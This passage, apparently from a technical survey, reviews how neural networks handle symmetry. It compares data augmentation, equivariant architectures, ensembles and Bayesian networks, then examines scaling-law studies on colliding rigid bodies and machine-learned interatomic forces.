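The symmetric weights are those with v = 0, where the loss has no slope in the v direction. Training from exactly v = 0 leads to u = 1 and a loss of 0.25, so an architecture that fixes v at 0 ends there too. Without that constraint, any small departure from v = 0 grows until v is about 0.71 or −0.71, where the loss is zero. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that training an equivariant architecture and training with augmentation have the same equivariant stationary points. They also construct cases in which such a point is stable for the equivariant architecture but unstable under augmentation. Any equivariant stationary point that is stable under augmentation is also stable for the equivariant architecture.

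Nordenfors and colleagues note that this result can support arguments both for and against constraining a network to be equivariant. The constraint makes it easier to remain equivariant, but it can also trap training at a poor solution that an unconstrained network would escape. However, an unconstrained network that leaves the equivariant weights may never return to them.

In their experiments, they trained small networks on handwritten digits with invariance to quarter turns imposed on the layers, then removed the constraint and continued with augmentation. When each step used the whole training set, the layers of networks with cross-shaped filters were only about 10⁻⁷ away from equivariance after 50 epochs. With random batches of 100 images, the distance was about 5 × 10⁻³ after just 50 steps, and with one image per step the layers drifted much further. A random batch does not contain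 all orientations of each image, so its gradient isn't symmetric. Networks with lopsided filters, whose shape changes under a quarter turn, drifted more even when every step used all the data.

Networks normally start from random weights, which are not equivariant. The theorem does not say that augmentation will make them so.

### Exact equivariance in an infinite ensemble

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that have the same architecture but start training from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel prove that when infinitely many, infinitely wide networks are trained on all transformed copies of the data, their average output is exactly equivariant at every stage of training, even on inputs unlike the training data. The individual networks are not equivariant, and the symmetry need not be built into their architecture.

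Their proof uses the fact that the average output of infinitely wide networks is a kernel prediction. The architecture determines the kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, which does not change during training. For fully connected networks, transforming both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so

k(gx, xᵢ) = k(x, g⁻¹xᵢ).

Transforming a test input therefore has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to every training input. The augmented training set already contains all transformed copies, so this only changes their order. If the labels are invariant, the prediction stays the same. Gerken and Kessel extend the argument to convolutional networks, some graph networks and equivariant outputs.

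Infinite width turned out to be unnecessary. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, start from the relation between inputs and weights in the previous section. If random starting weights w and gw are equally likely, augmented training treats them alike, so their trained versions are equally likely too. Averaging over all networks then gives

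average of f_w(gx) = average of g f_(g⁻¹w)(x) = g × average of f_w(x).

For every network that misclassifies a rotated digit, an equally likely network makes the same mistake in a different orientation, so the average treats all orientations alike. The proof also covers training in small batches with a random transformation for each example. It requires the shape of the layers to respect the symmetry, and the usual Gaussian starting weights then satisfy the condition on w and gw.

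An ensemble can be exactly equivariant without being accurate. For example, the infinitely wide ensemble is equivariant before training, when it predicts zero for every input.

### Finite ensembles and single networks

Real ensembles are finite, so the errors of their members do not cancel completely. Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees. They checked how often the three rotated versions of a test image received the same label as the original.

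| Filter shape | Digits | Photographs unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 99% | 96% |
| Lopsided | 97% | 89% |

Group averaging would take less computation here, since it gives exact invariance with four runs of a single network. But Gerken and Kessel point out that the spread of an ensemble's predictions gives an estimate of uncertainty, and that the memory an ensemble needs depends on the number of members rather than on the size of the group.

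For a continuous group such as all rotations, training can never include every transformed copy, and using a fixed set of transformations can leave errors for the others. If the set is a group, such as the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, the infinite ensemble is exactly equivariant to that smaller group. Drawing new random rotations throughout training avoids the limitation of a fixed set, according to Nordenfors and Flinth's theorem.

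But most people train a single network, and the ensemble theorems give no guarantee for it. It may treat orientations very differently even though the average over all possible training runs does not.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network needs only one training run but still averages over many networks. It learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each one. Training balances the fit to the data against closeness to a starting distribution called the prior. To make a prediction, the network draws several sets of weights from the learned distribution and averages the outputs.

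*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves that suitable distributions over network weights stay symmetric throughout training on fully augmented data if the prior and the initial distribution are symmetric. The average prediction over all weights is then exactly equivariant. If the prior is not symmetric, its effect on the training loss becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. Averaging over T draws of the weights instead of all possible weights adds an equivariance error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

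The condition on the initial distribution is stricter than the one for ensembles. Dong and colleagues mainly use independent Gaussian distributions, each with its own mean and variance. If the symmetry swaps two weights, their distributions must be identical, so their means must be equal. The mean weights therefore follow the same sharing rules as an equivariant architecture. Randomly chosen means do not follow these rules, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will correct them.

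In a test of the theory on small pictures of clothing under quarter turns, the mean squared equivariance error fell as the number of training images rose from 500 to 50,000. It fell from 0.057 to 0.033 with a symmetric prior and from 0.088 to 0.035 with a random prior. With 50,000 images, the effect of the prior had almost disappeared, as the theory predicts, but much of the equivariance error remained.

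Dong and colleagues also tried three ways of making the distribution symmetric. The first averages each filter over its rotations. The second averages across filters, following the block structure of a group convolution. The third, called orbit expansion, trains a network with a quarter of the channels and then fills the full network with rotated copies of the smaller network's filters. The table gives the results for 5,000 training images, each in all four orientations, with the symmetry imposed at the start. Consistency is the share of an image's four orientations that receive the most common label.

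| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 79.0% | 92.7% |
| Averaging each filter | 78.6% | 95.0% |
| Averaging across filters | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Orbit expansion | 80.4% | 96.3% |

All three methods made the predictions more consistent, but only orbit expansion also improved accuracy. The first method makes each filter look the same in all orientations. This restricts what the filter can detect, which may explain why the method did not improve accuracy.

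These results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights. They come from stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies every slope by the same number and so preserves the symmetry. AdamW, a common choice for large networks, adjusts the step size of each weight separately, which breaks a condition of the theorem. When Dong and colleagues used AdamW, imposing the symmetry earlier in training made the final network less equivariant.

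## Colliding rigid bodies at equal compute

The theorems about linear models and very wide networks cover the number of training examples a model needs but not the amount of computation. Computation is central to the best-known argument against building in knowledge, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods win in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in what they knew about the problem. This helped at first, but methods based on search and learning eventually outperformed these systems by using far more computation. Sutton includes symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things that designers should leave for their systems to discover.

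If this is right, an equivariant architecture should help small networks but lose its advantage as compute grows, because a large unconstrained model will learn the symmetry. The success of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures without an equivariant architecture, has encouraged this view.

But Sutton also says that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries. Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that people designed convolution to handle shifts, and that making networks learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Vision transformers have since learned to handle shifts about as well as convolutional networks of similar accuracy, but neither Sutton nor Brooks measured how much extra computation this learning requires.

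Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the errors of an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one on a single problem, modelling colliding rigid bodies. They trained both with the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

### Why error falls as a power law

The loss of a well-trained network often follows a power law,

L = F/C^γ,

where C is the compute used for training and γ is the scaling exponent. An architecture with a smaller F has a lower loss by the same factor at every budget. If it also has a larger γ, its advantage grows with scale. Sutton's argument implies that equivariant networks have a smaller γ, so that unconstrained ones eventually overtake them.

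*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric reason for power laws. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional space and the true function is smooth. With D training examples, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is typically proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the loss grows as the distance to the power m, it falls as D^(−m/d). With m = 2 and d = 4, four times as many examples halve the loss. A similar argument applies to the number of weights, since more weights let the network divide the space into smaller regions.

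In this picture, a continuous symmetry group can lower the dimension d and so raise the exponent, as Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved for kernel regression. But the effective dimension of real data is hard to determine, and the predicted relation between dimension and exponent was less clear for convolutional networks on standard image datasets than on artificial data.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents of language models depend little on the details of the data or the architecture, which mainly change the factor F. Part of their explanation relies on how these models predict probabilities for the next word, so it doesn't apply directly to predicting positions. For molecules, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that exponents differed between architectures. We therefore can't determine from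 theory how symmetry affects scaling on a new problem.

### Falling and colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide over two seconds, or 96 frames. Each object's surface is a mesh of 98 to 2,160 triangles, and an average scene has 5,470. The network receives the meshes at two moments and predicts the position of every corner one time step later. The loss is the mean squared error of these positions.

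Free flight is easy to predict, but collisions are hard because objects rarely touch at the corners of the triangles that make up their surfaces, and the forces change almost instantly on contact. A small network therefore does badly and a large one has plenty of room to improve, which makes the task suitable for studying scaling. The simulator also generates data easily, and the symmetry is exact.

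Both transformers treat each triangle as a token, one of the items that exchange information through attention. Neither receives the order of the triangles, so both are equivariant to reordering. To keep objects rigid, both predict a shift and a rotation for each triangle, average these over each object, and move the whole object by the result. The architectures differ in how they handle shifts, rotations and reflections of space, which together form the group E(3).

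### Sixteen numbers for a geometric object

The equivariant network is GATr, which *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) introduced for geometric problems in general. Its features include multivectors as well as ordinary numbers. A multivector is a list of 16 numbers in five groups, and different kinds of geometric object use different groups.

| Group | What it can hold |
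|---|---|
| 1 number | A quantity that no transformation changes |
| 4 numbers | A plane: its perpendicular direction and its distance from the origin |
| 6 numbers | A line: its direction and its position |
| 4 numbers | A point: its three coordinates and the number 1 |
| 1 number | A quantity that changes sign under reflection |

Multivectors can also hold transformations. A rotation or a shift uses the first group together with the group of six.

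The extra 1 makes it possible to handle shifts. A shift by t turns the four numbers (a, b), where a is three coordinates, into (a + bt, b), so it moves the point (p, 1) to (p + t, 1). Adding two points gives (p + q, 2), which represents their midpoint because dividing by the last number gives (p + q)/2. Subtracting them gives (p − q, 0), which represents a direction. A shift leaves it unchanged because its last number is 0. Most other E(3)-equivariant networks have only features that shifts leave unchanged, so they cannot represent absolute positions.

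An arbitrary linear map from one multivector to another has 256 weights, but an equivariant one has nine. Five each multiply one whole group. For example, a layer cannot double only the first coordinate of a point, because a rotation mixes the three coordinates. The other four weights each carry part of one group into the next.

GATr's attention compares multivectors with an inner product that does not change under E(3). This inner product has to leave out the coordinates of points, since a shift changes them. GATr therefore also multiplies multivectors together, which lets it compute distances and other new geometric features.

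### Gravity as an input

Gravity pulls in one direction, so the motion of falling objects is not symmetric under all rotations. An equivariant network cannot determine which way is down for a perfectly round ball at rest in empty space, so it must predict that the ball stays where it is.

Supplying the direction of gravity as an input solves this problem. Rotating the scene then rotates that direction too, and the ball should fall along the rotated direction. The true function, which takes both the objects and the direction of gravity as inputs, is equivariant under all of E(3).

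A designer could instead build in only the symmetries that still hold under gravity. *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (2026) does this for traffic, where driving on the right also rules out reflections. Its multivectors need 8 numbers instead of 16.

The ordinary transformer for colliding objects does not receive the direction of gravity, so Brehmer and colleagues augmented its training data only with horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical. This puts it at little disadvantage, because gravity points the same way in every scene.

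### The same compute with less data

In one series of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of unique training examples from about 370 to 37 million. They also kept the length of training the same, so the networks went through the smallest dataset more than 100,000 times and the largest once.

Without augmentation, the ordinary transformer had a higher loss than the equivariant one, and the gap widened as the dataset shrank. Augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of epochs. This agrees with the result for linear regression, where full augmentation and built-in symmetry give the same fit.

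With the largest dataset, augmentation made no difference because every example was already new. The equivariant transformer still had about half the loss of the non-equivariant network. Compute rather than data limited both networks here, and augmentation does not save compute.

### Half the loss at each budget

In the other series, Brehmer and colleagues varied the budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and tried several model sizes at each budget. They described the loss with the formula

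L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is now the number of training tokens. The fits were

ordinary: 1.27/N^0.909 + 0.202/D^0.379,
equivariant: 0.000282/N^0.348 + 469/D^0.734.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger network can be trained for fewer steps. An ordinary transformer needs about 6 FLOPs per weight and token, so training one with N weights on D tokens takes compute C = 6ND. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and about four more are needed to compute the gradient. In GATr, nine weights can be used in 256 multiplications. With the mixture of multivectors and ordinary numbers used here, GATr's training compute is about 61.2ND.

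At a fixed budget, 1% more weights means about 1% fewer tokens. The best split is where the gain from one balances the loss from the other:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Combining this condition with the budget gives the lowest loss for each amount of compute:

ordinary: L = 1.03/C^0.268,
equivariant: L = 0.14/C^0.236.

At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, C^0.268 is about 66,700 and C^0.236 is about 17,700, so the losses are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.79 × 10⁻⁵, respectively. The table gives the losses from the fitted formulas at four compute budgets.

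| FLOPs | Loss, ordinary | Loss, equivariant | Ratio | Best number of weights, ordinary | Best number of weights, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 250,000 | 3,900 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 | 490,000 | 19,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 960,000 | 89,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 | 1.9 million | 420,000 |

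Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes much more compute. According to the fit, the ordinary transformer would need about 12 times as many FLOPs to match the equivariant one's loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

The 95% confidence intervals for the exponents are 0.213 to 0.284 for the ordinary transformer and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one. They mostly overlap, so the results are consistent with a constant advantage of about a factor of 2. If the central values were exact, the advantage would shrink slowly and disappear at around 10²⁷ FLOPs. That is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so we can't use the fits to predict such a crossing or rule it out.

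The results therefore contradict the idea that symmetry helps only when data are scarce, but they do not refute Sutton's claim about the long run. Brehmer and colleagues point out that the largest language models took about 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, a million times the largest budget in their experiments. Their formula also predicts too low a loss for the largest equivariant models, so it may overstate the advantage of equivariance at that scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this two-term formula often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

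### More weights or longer training

According to the fits, a tenfold increase in compute should go towards about 2 times as many weights and 5 times as many tokens in the ordinary transformer, but about 5 times as many weights and 2 times as many tokens in the equivariant one. The values of α and β are nearly swapped between the two fits. Swapping them doesn't change the exponent for compute, αβ/(α + β), so the two transformers scale similarly with compute.

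Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a few multivectors are enough to describe free flight under gravity, so a tiny equivariant network does well. Reducing the loss further requires detecting collisions precisely, which takes many more ordinary features. They also mention more mundane explanations, such as better starting weights for the ordinary transformer or differences in the two networks' width and depth.

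If the multivector explanation is right, part of GATr's advantage comes from operations that suit rigid motion rather than from equivariance itself. The experiments can't separate the two effects because they don't include an unconstrained network with the same multivectors and products.

The best split also depends on how researchers tune their networks. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, reports that an early study of language models found that the best number of weights grows as C^0.73, while a later one found C^0.5. Researchers traced the difference to learning-rate schedules, uneven tuning and different ways of counting weights. The guide also shows that the best batch size changes with the length of training, but Brehmer and colleagues used one batch size throughout. Their exponents for the best split are therefore less certain than the gap in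 loss, which is visible in the individual runs.

### Operations and hours

Two models with the same number of FLOPs could differ tenfold in training time. The count covers only the linear layers and assumes that both networks use the hardware equally well. Large models and ordinary transformers performed more FLOPs per second, while GATr's many small operations left the graphics processor idle some of the time.

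A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of an advantage equivalent to 12 times the compute. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, chaitjo uses "hardware lottery" to describe how an architecture's fit with the available chips decides which ideas succeed. Ordinary transformers currently fit those chips better.

The slowdown may be smaller in larger networks because linear layers take up more of their running time. Bökman and colleagues saw the slowdown shrink with size in their mirror-symmetric image networks. The best equivariant network for 10¹⁸ FLOPs had only about 89,000 weights, which is very small for a modern graphics processor. Brehmer and colleagues expect larger batches and better code to help too.

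They tested only one task and two general-purpose architectures, and networks designed for collisions do better than either. On this task, the equivariant transformer needs fewer operations to reach a given loss, but whether it also takes less time depends on the implementation.

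## Forces between atoms: data needs and scaling

To simulate how a molecule moves, chemists need the force on every atom at every moment. They can calculate these forces from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A neural network trained on such calculations is much faster, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms. The training data are expensive, so a network that needs fewer examples saves a lot of money. This field has also produced the strongest evidence that the benefit of an equivariant architecture grows with compute, whereas for colliding rigid bodies the benefit stayed roughly constant.

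### Why an invariant energy gives equivariant forces

The network receives the type and position of each atom. It predicts one energy for the whole molecule and one force for each atom. Write E(x) for the energy at positions x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The force on atom i is

F_i(x) = −∂E/∂x_i.

Suppose that E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R. If atom i moves by a tiny step d, the energy falls by F_i(x)·d. In the rotated molecule, the same step is Rd, and the energy falls by F_i(Rx)·Rd. The two molecules have equal energies before the step and equal energies after it, so

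F_i(Rx)·Rd = F_i(x)·d = R F_i(x)·Rd.

The second equality holds because rotations preserve dot products. Since d can point in any direction, F_i(Rx) = R F_i(x), so the forces are equivariant.

For example, let two atoms at distance r have energy (r − 1)², like a spring with natural length 1. With one atom at the origin and the other at (2, 0), the force on the second atom is (−2, 0). After a quarter turn, the second atom is at (0, 2) and the force on it is (0, −2).

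Some networks output the forces directly instead of differentiating an energy. This is faster, but the forces may not be the negative gradient of any energy function, and they are equivariant only if the network's layers make them so.

### Distances, vectors and tensors

Most of these networks link each atom to all others within a cutoff distance, often about 6 ångströms (Å), or 6 ten-billionths of a metre. In each layer, every atom receives a message from each neighbour, and the network sums or averages these messages, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours. Messages normally use positions relative to the receiving atom, so shifting all the atoms together doesn't change the output. The main designs differ in how they handle rotations.

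An unconstrained network feeds the relative coordinates into an ordinary small network without restricting how they are used. An invariant network may use only the distance, which loses information about angles. Suppose an atom has two identical neighbours, each at distance 1. In a straight molecule their relative coordinates are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and in a molecule bent at a right angle they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distances are the same in both cases, so the messages are too. If each message instead carries the neighbour's relative coordinates, they add up to (0, 0) in the straight molecule and (1, 1) in the bent one. The lengths of these sums, 0 and 1.41, are invariant, so the network can use them to predict the energy.

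A link between the two outer atoms would also reveal the bend, as would supplying the angles. GemNet-OC, an invariant design, uses distances, angles between links and the twist angle between two planes of atoms, so each of its messages depends on four atoms instead of two.

EGNN stores several vectors for each atom alongside ordinary numbers. It computes invariant weights from the lengths of the differences between neighbouring atoms' vectors, then takes a weighted sum of the differences. Rotating the molecule rotates the vectors but does not change the weights, so the layer is equivariant.

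Summing the vectors from an atom to its neighbours can also fail to distinguish different arrangements. Suppose an atom has four identical neighbours at distance 1, forming two opposite pairs. The four vectors add up to zero whatever the angle between the pairs, but sums of products of their coordinates depend on this angle. With one pair along the x axis, the sums of x², y² and xy are 2, 2 and 0 if the pairs are at right angles, and 2.5, 1.5 and 0.87 if they are 60 degrees apart.

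Such products lead to features of order 2. In three dimensions, a feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so an ordinary number (order 0) has one component, a vector (order 1) has three, and a feature of order 2 has five. Higher-order features describe the arrangement of neighbouring atoms in finer detail.

A tensor product combines two features into new ones. Two vectors a and b have nine products a_i b_j. A rotation mixes these products, but they can be regrouped into three parts that rotate separately: the dot product (one number), the cross product (three numbers) and a feature of order 2 (five numbers). In general, features of orders ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ produce features of every order from |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| to ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. Fixed constants, the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, determine the regrouping. The network learns only how much weight to give each combination at each distance.

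Tensor products take a lot of computation. The network eSEN reduces it by rotating each link onto a fixed axis, where most components of the link's direction are zero. It then applies simpler linear layers and rotates the result back.

Vectors are enough in principle. Jegelka and Tahmasebi present a theorem that any function of a set of vectors that is equivariant to rotations and reflections can be written as a sum of those vectors, each multiplied by an invariant function of all their dot products. But each invariant function depends on all the vectors, while a message in EGNN or eSEN involves only two atoms. Higher-order features let a single layer retain more of the arrangement around an atom.

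### NequIP and a thousandfold saving in data

*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, which uses tensor products with features up to order 3. NequIP predicts an energy and differentiates it to get the forces. The paper reported that NequIP did better than existing models while using up to a thousand times less training data.

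The factor of a thousand comes from simulations of liquid water and ice, where an earlier network, DeepMD, trained on 133,500 structures and NequIP trained on 133. The table shows typical errors for two versions of NequIP, one trained almost entirely on forces and one with more weight on energies. Force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å), and energy errors are in meV per water molecule.

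| Simulation | Force error, NequIP (mostly forces) | Force error, NequIP (more energy) | Force error, DeepMD | Energy error, NequIP (mostly forces) | Energy error, NequIP (more energy) | Energy error, DeepMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | 12.2 | 51.4 | 40.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ice, 273 K | 10.4 | 57.8 | 43.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Ice, 330 K | 12.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
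| Ice, 238 K, high pressure | 10.1 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

NequIP's forces were much more accurate when it trained mostly on forces, but DeepMD's energies were better in every case. The claim therefore holds for forces but not for energies. The number of structures also understates the amount of data. Each structure of liquid water has 192 atoms, which give 576 force components and one energy, so 133 structures contain more than 76,000 training targets.

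NequIP and DeepMD differ in many ways besides equivariance, so Batzner and colleagues also trained versions of NequIP with different maximum feature orders to isolate the effect of equivariant features. They used 1,000 configurations of each molecule in revised MD-17, a standard collection. The table gives average force errors in meV/Å.

| Molecule | Order 0 only | Up to order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 |
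|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 41.9 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Ethanol | 13.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Naphthalene | 20.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Benzene | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Adding vectors brought most of the improvement. At order 3, NequIP also had lower force errors than kernel methods, which usually outperform neural networks on small datasets.

In another test, Batzner and colleagues trained on 10 to 1,000 structures of liquid water. As the training set grew, the error of the equivariant versions fell more steeply than that of the version with order 0 only. Earlier research had suggested instead that the scaling exponent for data depends on the dataset and not on the method, so a better method lowers the error only by a constant factor. Orders above 1 lowered the error further but did not make it fall any faster.

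A version with order 0 only and as many weights as the equivariant network gave a similar result on aspirin, so the extra weights did not explain the gain. This may not be typical, since Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) say in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that the savings in data often disappear when researchers control for the number of weights.

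These tests also don't compare built-in symmetry with data augmentation. The order-0 version uses only distances, so its energy is exactly invariant and its forces are exactly equivariant. Since NequIP has the same symmetry, its advantage over the order-0 version comes from the geometric information inside the network.

### Four architectures and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh included an unconstrained network and measured scaling with compute as well as data. They trained four networks, each for one pass through 34 million structures of neutral molecules (about 920 million atoms) from the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, and tested them on 27,000 other structures. The loss combined the errors in energy and forces, and all four networks predicted forces directly.

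They fitted the same kind of formula as in the rigid-body study, L = A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of atoms in the training data. They also fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget C as L = F/C^γ.

| Network | Information in its messages | Weights in largest model | α | β | γ | Reduction in loss from 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
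| Unconstrained | Raw relative coordinates | 79 million | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 2.7 times |
| EGNN | Vectors | 63 million | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 3.3 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 8.3 million | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 5.8 times |
| eSEN | Features up to order 4 | 3.7 million | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 16 times |

The last column is 1,000^γ. For the unconstrained network this is 10^(3 × 0.142) = 10^0.426, or about 2.7, and for eSEN it is 10^1.209, or about 16. Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the unconstrained network and less than 6 times as much for eSEN.

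According to the fits, the unconstrained network's loss was 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The gap also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical graphics processors, so it does not depend on counting only arithmetic operations. The gap persisted on a separate set of 4 million structures that included metal complexes, electrolytes and biomolecules.

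For all four networks, α and β are close, so the best way to use ten times as much compute is to increase both the number of weights and the amount of data about threefold. In the rigid-body study, the best split was very different for the two transformers.

### Augmentation, a symmetry penalty and averaging

In the main experiment, the unconstrained network was trained on each molecule only once, so augmentation could add little. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also trained on 1% of the data for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. Random rotations prevented this and restored an exponent of about 0.14, the same as with fresh data. But eSEN kept its steeper exponent on the repeated data, so its lead over the augmented network continued to grow.

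The next experiment added a penalty to the loss for errors in predicting the energy and rotated forces of five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent for data rose slightly and the exponent for weights fell, which left the exponent for compute unchanged. Each training step took six times as much compute, so the network had a higher loss than before at the same total compute. This penalty is close to ordinary data augmentation, and a different one might work better.

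Averaging the trained unconstrained network's predictions over 32 rotations reduced the loss only slightly, and more rotations brought almost no further gain. This suggests that inconsistency across orientations accounts for only a small part of the network's error. The theorem about group averaging does not apply exactly, because the loss is not a squared error, but averaging should still have clearly reduced the loss if the symmetry error were large. The unconstrained network seems to do worse mainly because it learns more slowly how the forces depend on the atoms' arrangement.

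### What the exponents measure

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that researchers should not leave a model to discover symmetry, especially at large scale. Their results support using eSEN's design for this task, but are weaker evidence that symmetry is why it works well.

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all built to respect rotations, so symmetry alone can't explain why their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The step from the unconstrained network to EGNN, which adds the symmetry, is the smallest in the table. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN even though it has only invariant features, while EGNN also has vectors. The exponents increase with the angular detail in a message, whether that detail comes from angles among four atoms or from high-order features. Raising eSEN's maximum order from 2 to 4 improved its exponent without changing its symmetry, which supports this explanation.

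The study did not include an unconstrained network with equally detailed messages, which would be a useful test. The four networks also differ in depth. The unconstrained network has 5 layers, because more layers made it worse, while EGNN and eSEN have 12. GemNet-OC has 4 layers but uses a 10 Å cutoff instead of 6 Å. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned the learning rate and batch size of three networks at a size of about a million weights and used published settings for eSEN.

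The experiments were also small by industrial standards. Each model had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the formula C = 6ND gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the largest unconstrained run. The fits assume that the loss could fall to zero. If its lower limit is above zero, the steep line for eSEN must flatten as the loss approaches that limit. The 95% confidence interval for eSEN's exponent is 0.401 to 0.406 when fitted directly to the best runs, but 0.342 to 0.451 when derived from the formula for weights and data. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the design of the networks.

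Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out pretraining by denoising, in which a network first learns to remove random noise from atomic positions. Orb, a family of unconstrained models, was pretrained this way, so the exponent of 0.142 may not apply to unconstrained models trained in the best way.

### Why the gap did not widen for rigid bodies

The two transformers that Brehmer and colleagues trained on rigid bodies had similar compute exponents, so the equivariant one kept a roughly constant lead.

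Part of the difference may come from the order of the features. The equivariant transformer's multivectors contain only quantities that transform like scalars or vectors under rotation, so they have no features of order 2 or higher. Its closest counterpart among the molecular networks is EGNN, whose exponent was 0.031 above that of the unconstrained network. With that difference in exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute widens the gap by a factor of only 1.24. The two studies' results for vector features therefore differ much less than the figure of 0.403 suggests.

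The studies also used different unconstrained networks. The rigid-body study used a transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried an ordinary transformer on molecules, but its loss soon stopped improving, so they used a local message-passing network instead. If better unconstrained designs exist for molecules, their result overstates the gap between equivariant and unconstrained networks.

The tasks also differ. The force on an atom depends on the detailed arrangement of its neighbours, which higher-order features describe well. These features may be less useful for detecting collisions, the hard part of the rigid-body task.

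The dimensions removed by symmetry can explain only a small part of the gap. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate that ignoring a molecule's position and orientation lowers the dimension of the problem by 6 and raises the exponent by a fraction 6/(d − 6), where d is the original dimension. Molecules in the large dataset average 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, so the gain is 6/75, or 8%, which would raise an exponent of 0.142 to 0.153. Even for a molecule of five atoms, the exponent would reach only 0.237. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point and call for a new theory of why the exponents differ so much.

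### Evidence from materials

Tests on crystals and other materials give mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared EquiformerV2, an equivariant network with higher-order features, with an ordinary transformer. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.242 for EquiformerV2 and 0.052 for the transformer. Ten times as much data would therefore reduce the loss by a factor of 1.75 for EquiformerV2 and 1.13 for the transformer. But the transformer received absolute positions and the numbering of the atoms, so it lacked symmetry under shifts and reordering as well as rotations. Trikha and colleagues also consider their transformer results insufficient to establish a scaling law.

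Strong unconstrained models can match or outperform equivariant ones. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, by Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), compares three networks on training sets of 10,000 to 1.16 million structures. M3GNet uses invariant features, MACE uses equivariant ones, and PET is unconstrained. PET performed best on the evaluation tasks, and MACE usually did better than M3GNet. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that PET models trained on large datasets match leading equivariant networks in accuracy and speed.

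This shows that an unconstrained network can compete at current scales, but it does not refute the steeper exponents for equivariant networks. Keane and colleagues kept the size of each network fixed and did not equalise compute. PET also used a cutoff of 8.5 Å, compared with 6 Å for MACE and 5 Å for M3GNet, so each atom received information from a larger region.

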